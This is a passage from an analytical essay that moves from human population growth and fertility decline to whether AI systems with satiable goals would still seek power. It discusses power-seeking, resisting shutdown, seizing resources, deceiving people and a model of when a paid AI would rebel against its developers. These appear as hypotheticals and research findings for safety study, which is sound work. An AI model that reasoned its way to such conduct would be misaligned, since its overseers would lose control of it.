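Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful ideas for everyone. If g is the rate at which each person adds to technology, then:

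growth rate of technology = g · p

growth rate of population = g · p/(1−α)

The second line follows from the first because population rises and falls with technology. In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises as the population gets larger, because more people means more inventors, whereas in the logistic equation it falls. If g is zero, nobody invents anything, and the human population behaves much like the rabbits on the island.

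In Kremer's data, each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. At that rate, each doubling should take half as long as the last:

| Increase in population | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | about 110 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | about 45 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | about 50 years |

Technology might have sped up for other reasons and population followed, so the match for the first two doublings doesn't prove that more people caused more invention. Kremer looked for a better test in places cut off from one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

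| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmania had neither, and its people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island the population died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 probability that the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance.

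That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and a large continent also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate. The model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that technology sped up everywhere at its own pace.

### Where the acceleration stopped

The model's simplest version implies that the population will become infinite on a particular date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a similar curve to 24 historical population estimates, without using any economics, and calculated the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. On such a curve, the next doubling always takes about half the time left before that date. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that by this formula the population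 should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The exact date, 13 November, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", controlling population much as a thermostat controls temperature.

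Von Foerster's formula stayed close to the real population until the 1990s, although growth had been slowing since the 1960s. Kremer explains the slowdown by dropping the assumption that population adjusts to technology at once. If inventions make it possible to support 3% more people each year but the population grows by only 2%, output per head rises. Kremer assumes, as fertility studies suggested, that population growth increases with income while people are poor and decreases once they are fairly rich. Faster invention therefore makes people richer, and eventually they have fewer children.

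When Kremer wrote, the slowdown was so recent that his main statistical test couldn't distinguish it from chance, but it is now unmistakable. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. The full report, *World Population Prospects 2024*, gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

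A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Using UN figures, Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that fertility is below that level in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which hold about 68% of the world's people.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak. They published *Terra Incognita: The Economics of a Shrinking World* in August 2026 (English title from INFOX.ru's *Уровень рождаемости в мире упал ниже необходимого для воспроизводства уровня*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), they estimate that world fertility has fallen to 2.2 or lower and has probably dropped below replacement this year. The replacement level for the whole world is a little above 2.1, because more children die young in poor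 countries. In their model the population peaks at nine billion in 2056. It keeps growing until then because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

### Why people have fewer children

When food was short, a human population could stop growing for the same reasons as a population of hares. Today birth rates are lowest in some of the richest societies in history, where parents could feed many more children than they have. This looks like bounded motive, though whether it is depends on why people have fewer children.

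Contraception is one possible explanation for falling birth rates. Like other animals, humans may multiply without wanting descendants, as long as they want sex and look after their young. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) includes this idea among the evolutionary explanations and calls it *adaptive lag*. On this view, natural selection never equipped people to choose the best family size, and modern contraception has separated sex from births, so drives that are as strong as ever now produce fewer children.

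However, people limited their families before modern contraceptives existed. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert, who carry their children for longer where there are many predators and so wait longer before conceiving again. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* found that short parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to stop having children early. The children of parents who stopped early grew taller on average than those of parents who didn't. Contraception makes it easier to have fewer children, but people must also have a reason to use it.

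Birth rates may have fallen because children have become more expensive. When wages are high, a parent who stays at home gives up more income, and when good jobs require long schooling, each child depends on its parents for longer. Parents may then do better with two well-educated children than with six who have little schooling. If Lack's explanation for small clutches also holds for people, small families should eventually have more descendants than large ones.

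### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using records of 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They traced these people's descendants up to 2009 through Swedish registers.

People who grew up in small families did better at school and at work. Those from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, even after Goodman and colleagues allowed for the parents' social position. They were also much less likely to go to university and had lower family incomes later in life. The advantage of a small family was greatest when the parents were well off. Most of these differences persisted but shrank among grandchildren and great-grandchildren.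 The number of children in the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

But people with small families left fewer descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated how many copies of each person's genes their living descendants would pass on, giving less weight to more distant descendants. This number rose in a straight line with the person's number of children, even in the largest families. The number of children that would have left the most descendants was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

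So Lack's explanation doesn't fit these Swedes, but it may have fitted people in harsher times. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports evidence from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finnish church records that having more children reduced those children's survival and reproduction. Four generations may also be too few to reveal every benefit of wealth. Sweden had no famine or war in those years, and richer families might have lost fewer children in a disaster. The Swedish data come from one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and Bolund (2017) notes that results on this subject conflict.

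Women in the Uppsala cohort who had children had their first child at an average age of 24.6, so mostly between 1940 and 1955, before the contraceptive pill went on sale. Their generation already had small families.

### Costs that depend on aims

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, whose theory Goodman and colleagues discuss, proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to weigh having children against them. For most of human history, this drive left people with more descendants, because wealthier parents raised more surviving children. In a modern economy, nearly all children survive anyway, and parents can keep investing in a child's education almost without limit. The same drive now leads people to have fewer descendants than they could. The Swedish results fit this account well.

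It is harder to say whether the parents Kaplan describes stop having children because of cost or because of what they want. Suppose a couple has 12 units of income to spend on children, and a child needs two units to survive, so they can raise six. Two generations later, a couple in the same family has 48 units but thinks a child needs a good education, which brings the cost to 24 units per child, so they raise two. They spend all 48 units and may well say that they can't afford a third child, but at their grandparents' standard they could raise 24. The cost that stops them follows from their own aims, although they didn't choose the labour market that rewards education.

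Unlike a sated mouse, which gains nothing from another meal, these parents might be very glad of a third child if it could have the same upbringing at little cost. In the Swedish cohort, men from poorly paid families were more often childless, and those from better-off families had more children. This hints that some people wanted more children than they had, since a better start in life should have made less difference if everyone had been having exactly as many as they wanted. But men from better-off families may also have wanted more children.

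People's aims can also change without any change in cost, because they learn from others how many children are normal and what else is worth doing. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility falling in rich and poor countries, in conservative and liberal societies, and among people of different religions, and that the recent decline is increasingly among poorer and less educated people. Income alone, which Kremer's model uses to explain fertility, is difficult to reconcile with this pattern. The spread of new ideas about family life would explain it better. However, schooling and city housing have spread too, so costs could be part of the reason even among the poor.

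Contraception seems to be mainly a means of having fewer children, while rising costs and changing aims explain why people use it. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes, but it does show that a species can stop multiplying without running short of food, and that this can go against what natural selection favours.

### Fewer births, more resources

People may use more resources even when population growth slows, though how much they use depends on the measure. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) estimated how much of the growth of the world's land plants humans take. It counted what people and their livestock harvest, graze or burn, plus the growth lost where fields or roads replaced natural vegetation. Between 1910 and 2005, this total rose from 13% to 25% of what natural vegetation would have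 produced.

| | Total in 2005, compared with 1910 | Per person in 2005, compared with 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.7 times | |
| Plant growth taken | 2.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Economic output | 17.6 times | 4.7 times |

Other estimates of the human share are higher. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites one of 33%, and *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* gives about 40% if indirect use is included.

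Plant growth taken per person fell because people found other ways to get what they wanted, not because they wanted less. Food production per head rose by about 20% in most of the world after 1961. Coal, oil and gas replaced firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen, which in Austria had needed 15 to 20% of all farmland and harvested plants before 1950. Better crop yields also meant that farming wasted less of the land's potential. For every tonne of carbon that people harvested in plants, the land lost about 2.1 tonnes of plant growth early in the twentieth century and 1.6 tonnes by 2005.

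The human appetite for food does look bounded, since nobody eats many times as much as their great-grandparents did. But supplying that food takes far more energy than it used to. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* estimates that hunter-gatherers used about a tenth of a calorie to obtain one calorie of food. By around 1900, farming in developed countries used about one calorie for each calorie of food it produced, and the figure is now ten or more. A person today may therefore eat about as much as a hunter-gatherer while using a hundred times as much energy to get it.

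People also accumulate things for reasons other than hunger. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that in 2020 the mass of everything people had made, including buildings, roads and plastic, exceeded the mass of all living things for the first time. By comparison, the bodies of 8.3 billion people weigh only about 0.4 billion tonnes, assuming an average of 50 kilograms each.

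Krausmann and colleagues use a forecast in which the world economy grows to about 3.5 times its 2005 size by 2050 while the population grows by 43%, so output per person would be 2.4 times as large. Economic output can grow faster than resource use because some of it, such as music lessons, uses little material. If past gains in efficiency continue, Krausmann and colleagues expect the human share of plant growth to rise to only 27–29% by 2050, but growing crops and trees for energy on a very large scale could raise it to 44%.

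Economic output shows little sign that humans are close to having enough, though birth rates alone might suggest it. The two are related, because parents who have fewer children may spend more on each child and on themselves.

### Whether human wants stayed the same

If human drives stayed the same while technology improved, history would be a long release from constraints, and population growth would show that people had always wanted more than they could get. Inherited drives probably did stay much the same in recent centuries. The population doubled between about 1930 and 1974, less than two human generations, which left little time for natural selection to strengthen a drive.

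What people want also depends on what they learn, which can change much faster than their genes. No gene specifies a wish for a university degree, even if the wish for status comes from natural selection. In one society a family gains status by owning cattle, and in another by sending its children to a good school. The same inherited drive might favour many children in the first society and few in the second. Human history is therefore a poor test of how people respond when things become easier to get, because inventions also changed people's aims. Farming, for example, gave people a use for land and stored grain that a wandering hunter had no reason to want.

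The fall in family size was also too fast to be mainly genetic. The Uppsala cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort itself had 1.7. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the parents' average excludes childless people and overrepresents large families. Cohort members who had children averaged 2.3. Selection still can't explain the fall, because people who had more children left more descendants.

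Selection might reverse the decline in the long run. If people who want large families reliably pass that wish on to their children, such people should become more common, like the unrestrained breeders that undermine Wynne-Edwards's theory. Those breeders needed 20 generations to take over, which would be about 500 years for humans. But in Uppsala, the tendency to have many children hardly passed from parents to children. People from families of seven or more had only 0.05 of a standard deviation more children than people from families of one or two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

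## Whether a satiable motive stays bounded in a more capable agent

People eat about as much as their great-grandparents did, but they use far more energy and own far more things. Someone whose appetite for food has a limit may still never have enough of everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the same of very capable machines. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives three reasons why a machine with mostly satiable preferences would probably keep taking resources.

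### Three reasons to keep going

One reason is that a single insatiable preference can be enough to make an agent keep acquiring resources. Suppose a machine wants to keep a laboratory running, which takes ten units of energy, and also has a weak but insatiable interest in knowing more digits of pi. Each unit of energy spent on pi is worth only 0.001 to the machine. If it can get a million units without effort or risk, it will use ten for the laboratory and 999,990 for pi, so its weakest preference will account for nearly all the energy it uses. But if the effort or risk of getting each unit outweighs that benefit, at 0.002 per unit, it will stop at ten. The argument therefore requires both an insatiable preference and resources that take little effort or risk to acquire.

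Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more complicated a machine's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be satisfied. If a machine has 20 goals and each has a 10% chance of being insatiable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 88%.

Uncertainty could also lead a machine to keep using resources after it has reached its goal. For example, a machine might want only to have a particular car painted red. After painting the car, it may still doubt its cameras or memory, and it can use more resources to check.

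The machine may also want the car to stay red, and so build defences around it. The further into the future it cares about the car's colour, the more reason it has to do this. If the yearly risk that someone repaints the car is one in a million, a machine that cares only about today can ignore it. Over a million years, the same risk adds up to a 63% chance that someone repaints the car. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine gathering matter now in case distant aliens arrive millions of years later.

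A sated mouse has little reason to do any of this, since it doesn't doubt that it has eaten. The arguments apply to a planner whose goal is a lasting state of the world. A machine whose goal concerns only its own present state has less to check and defend.

### How much extra certainty is worth

We can test the argument about certainty with a simple model. Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine, and that using x units of resources gives it this probability of success:

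p = 1 − e^(−x/10)

Each unit costs c, measured on the same scale as success. The machine does best by continuing until one more unit adds no more to its probability of success than it costs:

e^(−x/10)/10 = c

x = 10 · ln(1/(10c))

If c is 0.001, the machine stops at about 46 units. If its abilities improve and c falls to 0.00001, it stops at about 92. This hundredfold drop in c only doubles the resources the machine uses. For it to use 1,000 units, c would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

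The result is different if doubt shrinks more slowly. If the probability of success is 1 − 1/(1 + x), one more unit adds 1/(1 + x)² to that probability, so the machine stops at 1/√c − 1. The same fall in c now moves the stopping point from about 31 units to 315. The table also includes a case in which doubt shrinks even more slowly.

| Doubt left after x units | Stops at, if c is 0.001 | Stops at, if c is 0.00001 | Doubt left when it stops |
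|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−x/10) | 46 | 92 | 1%, then 0.01% |
| 1/(1 + x) | 31 | 315 | 3.2%, then 0.32% |
| 1/√(1 + x) | 62 | 1,356 | 12.6%, then 2.7% |

If each additional nut takes the same effort to get, an animal like B would take ten nuts at either level of effort. Animal A, for which every nut is worth 1, would never stop. A machine that seeks certainty falls between them. It would eventually stop, but it would take more before stopping if resources were easier to get.

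The most realistic row depends on the source of the doubt. If the machine keeps checking the car and each check has the same independent chance of catching a mistake, doubt falls exponentially, as in the first row. If every check uses the same faulty camera, doubt may fall slowly or stop falling. If no amount of resources could reduce the doubt, it would give the machine no reason to gather them.

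If c is exactly zero, none of the three machines ever stops, because a little more certainty is always worth having when getting it has no downside. It isn't obvious why c would be above zero for a machine that wants only a red car. Unlike an animal, it has no other needs, and it need not find work unpleasant. The main downside would be that its own activity might endanger the car, for instance by alarming people who could switch the machine off. If each further unit of resources added a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the car, c would be 0.001. For a machine that nobody could stop, c might be almost zero.

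Greater capability can weaken a limit that seemed to come from bounded motive, even when the goal hasn't changed. It may weaken the limit a little or remove it, depending on how doubt shrinks and what drawbacks remain.

### A finite goal can still be large

Even a machine that eventually stops may take more than people can spare. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a finite goal may still require a whole solar system. The machine might also see humans as competitors, or as people who could build a rival machine. It would begin its work on Earth and might ruin the planet before reaching its goal, simply because it didn't care about the people living there.

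They compare this to what humans have done to chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm, but people also want land and timber, so they destroy the forests where chimpanzees live. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't stop them, because they can use the forest land too.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It divides the universe into regions and defines the agent's total utility as the sum of its utilities for the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. Some actions in such a region produce more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that give back more energy than they took to make. Such an action never leaves the agent worse off, and it leaves the agent better off if its best plan elsewhere needs the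 extra resources.

In this model, an agent's indifference to people doesn't protect them. But the last condition matters for satiable goals, because an agent that can already achieve everything it wants gains nothing from extra resources and has no more reason to take them than to leave them. The model also leaves out laziness, since effort counts against a plan only if it uses up resources the agent needs.

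### Aiming for good enough

One natural remedy is to build a machine that accepts an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. In the calculation about certainty, a satisficer that required a 99% chance of a red car could stop at 46 units, however easy it became to get more.

But a satisficer doesn't have to choose the most modest option that meets its standard. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define it as an agent that chooses at random among all the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can let a ghost kill him at once or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. One of these three outcomes is worth 10 to the agent, another 5 and the last 0, and the threshold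 is 3. There are six ways to assign the values:

| Value of dying | Number of assignments | Chance that a satisficer stays alive | Chance that a maximiser stays alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0% |

The satisficer is never more likely to die than to live, even when dying is the outcome it values most. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a similar tendency holds for a wide range of decision rules whenever one choice keeps more outcomes open than another. One such rule is to pick at random from the best tenth of the options, if every option was equally likely to begin with. They call these rules *retargetable*, meaning that swapping the values of two outcomes can swap the agent's choice. They call the tendency power-seeking because a player who stays alive can still bring about several outcomes.

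The tendency to stay switched on gets stronger as the number of reachable outcomes grows. Suppose a machine can reach 100 outcomes, 99 of which require it to stay switched on, and 50 of the 100 are good enough, including being switched off. If it picks at random among those 50, it will choose being switched off only one time in 50.

Yet we can infer little from the result about how much an agent wants. Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer and the maximiser both stay alive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignored its values and picked one of the three outcomes at random would do the same, because two of the three require staying alive. The proof also applies only to rules based solely on the options' expected utilities. It doesn't cover a satisficer that takes the acceptable option requiring the least effort, which is closer to what most people mean by being easily satisfied.

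Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would be safe either. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the hypothetical example of someone who hates doing any more work than necessary and can create a hard-working servant. Building the servant may be the laziest plan available, but the servant could then do a great deal that its maker would never have bothered to do.

They also ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Anyone who accepts was held back by the effort required, much like animal A, though their laziness looked like contentment. As goals take less effort to achieve, laziness limits an agent less.

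They accept that developers could train a machine to act lazy, but predict that the laziness would not last in a machine capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a plan to push the world in some direction is structurally simpler than a plan to push it only a little and build nothing that pushes harder. They offer no experiment to support this judgement about how minds work.

### The gap between useful and pursued

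The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind establish much less than people take from them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

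Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent won't necessarily pursue something useful, since doing so may conflict with something else it values. Even an agent that does pursue money or power may want only a modest amount.

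This is a good reply to the idea that more complicated goals make a machine more dangerous. If each of 20 goals has a 10% chance of being insatiable, each might also have, say, a 10% chance of counting against harming people, and the chance that at least one does is again 88%. The outcome then depends on how strong that goal is compared with the machine's other goals. The chimpanzees show that a weak concern may not be enough to prevent harm.

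Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, on which the satisficing result builds. According to the theorem, most ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes favour staying switched on. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it already has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he isn't likely to rob anyone just because he would if those values were swapped.

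Thorstad illustrates the problem with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose that instead of being switched off, a machine can permanently enter a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of value favour entering it. Either such machines are easy to make safe, or a sophisticated machine would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad finds the second answer plausible, but accepting it means no longer relying on the number of outcomes.

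None of this shows that machines will have scruples or modest goals. Whether they do depends on where their motives come from. But Thorstad's argument shows that anyone making a convincing case for danger has to address what a machine wants and how strongly it wants it.

### When more power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited form of the thesis. Tarsney imagines an agent that always maximises its expected utility and whose values are generated at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent's power consists of the probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers every set of probabilities that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position also lets the agent make any outcome somewhat more likely than the other position allows, the agent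 is almost certain to choose it.

The proof of the stronger result uses the same reasoning as the argument about the red car. Whatever the agent could do before, it can now move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The result can't apply to an agent that could already guarantee its favourite outcome, because no probability is left to move. So Tarsney's theorem supports the argument about certainty only for an agent that still doubts it will get that outcome.

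Tarsney points out that an agent may run some risk to gain power. How much risk depends on how much it stands to gain. Suppose the painting machine is 99.99% sure of a red car, and seizing a factory would make it completely sure. If it would lose the car by failing, it should try only when its chance of failure is below one in 10,000. A nearly satisfied machine therefore still has a motive to seize power, but it has reason to act on that motive only when success is almost guaranteed.

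Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does. It is tempting to say that the position with more options gives more power, but having more options doesn't always make a position more attractive. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
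| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, option one | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, option two | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

In this example, an agent can go up, which leaves it one option, or down, which leaves it two. It will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. If its values are random, it is equally likely to go either way, despite the extra option from going down. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't rank its choices by power. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them do almost anything they could have done otherwise.

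### Agents without a single goal

All of these models give the agent one number to maximise. Heylighen argues that no real intelligence could work that way. He cites the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who described pursuing a goal as keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. These interactions make the number of possible outcomes grow explosively, so no physical computer could evaluate them all. Heylighen concludes that a realistic utility function can't be computed, and that this rules out instrumental convergence.

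The description fits animals well, but the conclusion seems too strong. People can't evaluate every possible future either, but they still know that savings are useful. An agent needs only a rough idea of what would help in order to pursue it.

Keeping variables within limits doesn't guarantee modest behaviour either. A machine that must keep a building between 18 and 22 degrees has a satiable goal, but if it can plan, it may still seek a spare generator, a stock of fuel and a way to stop people from turning it off. As with the red car, how far it goes depends on how long it must hold the temperature and how sure it must be of succeeding. Heylighen's account gives better grounds for expecting a machine to have several goals that restrain one another than for expecting it never to seek resources.

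### Experiments with bounded rewards

Computer experiments can test whether a learning system with a bounded reward behaves as the theory predicts. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, and slower runs earned less.

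The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly until the agent met it. The drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it began at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, the agent earned a reward whenever the drive fell and lost one whenever it rose. Added up over an episode, everything in between cancels:

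(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T₋₁₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

An agent's total from meeting its needs can't exceed 0.75, however often it meets them, because the drive can't fall below zero.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. The best plan was still to solve the task. On the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 points by resetting its needs once or twice and then going to the goal, compared with at most 0.75 if it ignored the goal. But only two of 80 training runs with the reset action learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another task, none of the 20 runs with the reset action learned to solve it, while all 20 without it did.

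The agents with the reset action kept their needs very low and earned 93% to 96% of the maximum possible reward for doing so. The cap on total reward did not limit how often they used the action, which in a typical run was between 39 and 173 times an episode, depending on the settings.

Most runs reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task first. Few of these failures, then, could be cases of an agent losing interest in a task it had learned. The agents' choices stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests that even random behaviour used the reset action often enough to earn almost the full reward from the needs, which drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study didn't test this explanation.

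Charging the agents for each use of the reset action changed the result:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Other agents fell into repetition without any reset action. When needs grew quickly, many of them kept picking up and dropping the key. At one rate of growth, this happened in 18 of 20 runs. The agents continued even though this relieved only one need and left the other two high, which made their total reward negative.

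The test environments were tiny, and Metoyer used a single learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. The environments also contained nothing to seize and no one who might take the reset action away. So the study can't show whether a more capable machine would remain inactive once its needs were met or act to protect its supply. It does show that a system's learned behavior can differ greatly from the behavior its reward favors, which weakens any safety argument based on the reward alone.

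In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would keep maximising when the task called for balance. The models had to control simple simulated environments over many steps. In some, they had to keep one quantity in a healthy range, and in others several at once.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report failures that resemble runaway optimisation. These failures are evidence against the assumption that language models are safe from the problem because they only predict text. They are weaker evidence about the models' motives, since a model may push a number too high because it misunderstood or lost track of the task. The tests also used simplified environments and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

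### Paying a machine to stay satisfied

If some of a machine's unwanted preferences are satiable, its developers could satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends this for preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score. It compares them to human hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but people who get hungry can still be good when food is easy to get honestly.

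Under the proposal, developers try to measure how large a payment is needed. They give the machine a task and offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the machine is roughly indifferent between the two. They then give it that payment on every task unless they catch it undermining their control.

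Suppose the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the machine and the thing it wants most is worth 1. The guaranteed payment is then worth 0.99. If the machine believes with probability q that the developers will really pay, cooperating is worth 0.99q. Rebelling is worth p, its chance of success, assuming that failure brings only the neutral outcome. So it should rebel only if:

p > 0.99 · q

A machine that fully trusts its developers to pay would need a better than 99% chance of success. The threshold falls to 89% if it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will pay, and to just under 50% if it thinks the chance is 50%. Keeping promises to the machine therefore matters about as much as the size of the payment.

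The threshold also assumes that the machine wants nothing else that rebellion could bring. Suppose taking control would also satisfy an insatiable preference, making success worth 10 instead of 1. With q at 90%, the machine should then rebel if its chance of success is above about 9%. One strong preference that the developers failed to find could remove most of the protection.

Redwood Research acknowledges this problem and adds that payment could make it worse. If 90% of a machine's unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part leaves the desire for power to drive the machine's behavior, although the machine would still risk losing its payment if caught. A well-paid machine might also try less hard at its work, and training it to try harder might make it want more than the developers can easily provide.

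It is also difficult to find out what a machine wants. In a small trial, Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 Opus could choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of something cheap that it wanted more. It mostly denied having preferences of its own. That may have been true, or it may have had preferences that it thought it shouldn't admit to. A machine might also misjudge its chances and rebel when it was likely to fail.

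The proposal is meant mainly for machines that can't yet overpower their developers but whose wish for a high score makes them careless or dishonest in work that people find hard to check. Redwood Research doesn't expect it to keep working as machines become vastly more powerful than humanity. Even if a machine has complete trust and no hidden preferences, the payment restrains it only while the machine estimates its chance of taking control at below 99%. Raising the payment would raise that threshold, but never above 100%, and a sufficiently capable machine might be almost certain of success.

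## Where artificial agents get their motives, and what each answer predicts

A marmot stops feeding when it is full, probably because its ancestors gained nothing from eating more. Machines have no such ancestry, which Zador and LeCun found reassuring, but they do go through other kinds of selection. Developers adjust a system during training, choose which version to release and withdraw versions customers dislike. How far the evidence from animals applies to machines depends on how closely these processes resemble natural selection.

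### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the pressures shaping AI systems resemble natural selection closely enough to be dangerous. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

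AI systems appear to meet all three. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and make more copies of those that work well. The systems don't have to reproduce to pass on their traits, because a company can copy those traits by imitating a rival's product.

Hendrycks expects the most widespread systems to be "selfish", meaning that their behavior spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. Competitors will then have to copy it or lose business. Agents that deceive people or resist being switched off could spread in the same way.

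Agents that cut corners would need only a small advantage to become the majority. Suppose they start as 1% of the agents in use, and each month their numbers grow by 10% relative to those of honest agents. They would make up about half of all agents after four years and 90% after six, much as unrestrained breeders take over a restrained population. Hendrycks thinks that carefully designing agents' motives, limiting their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation could prevent this.

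### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. People have bred many dogs to be obedient and gentle, often by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting, but the prediction of selfishness assumes that nobody does. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and today's AI systems fit that definition.

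In the example above, people could reverse the trend by withdrawing a tenth of the corner-cutting agents every month, because 1.1 × 0.9 is slightly less than 1. If they withdrew only a twentieth, those agents would still take over, though more slowly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a threshold in a more detailed model, in which people give extra resources to systems whose behaviour they prefer. If people don't choose these systems accurately enough, selection favours systems with no alignment with human interests.

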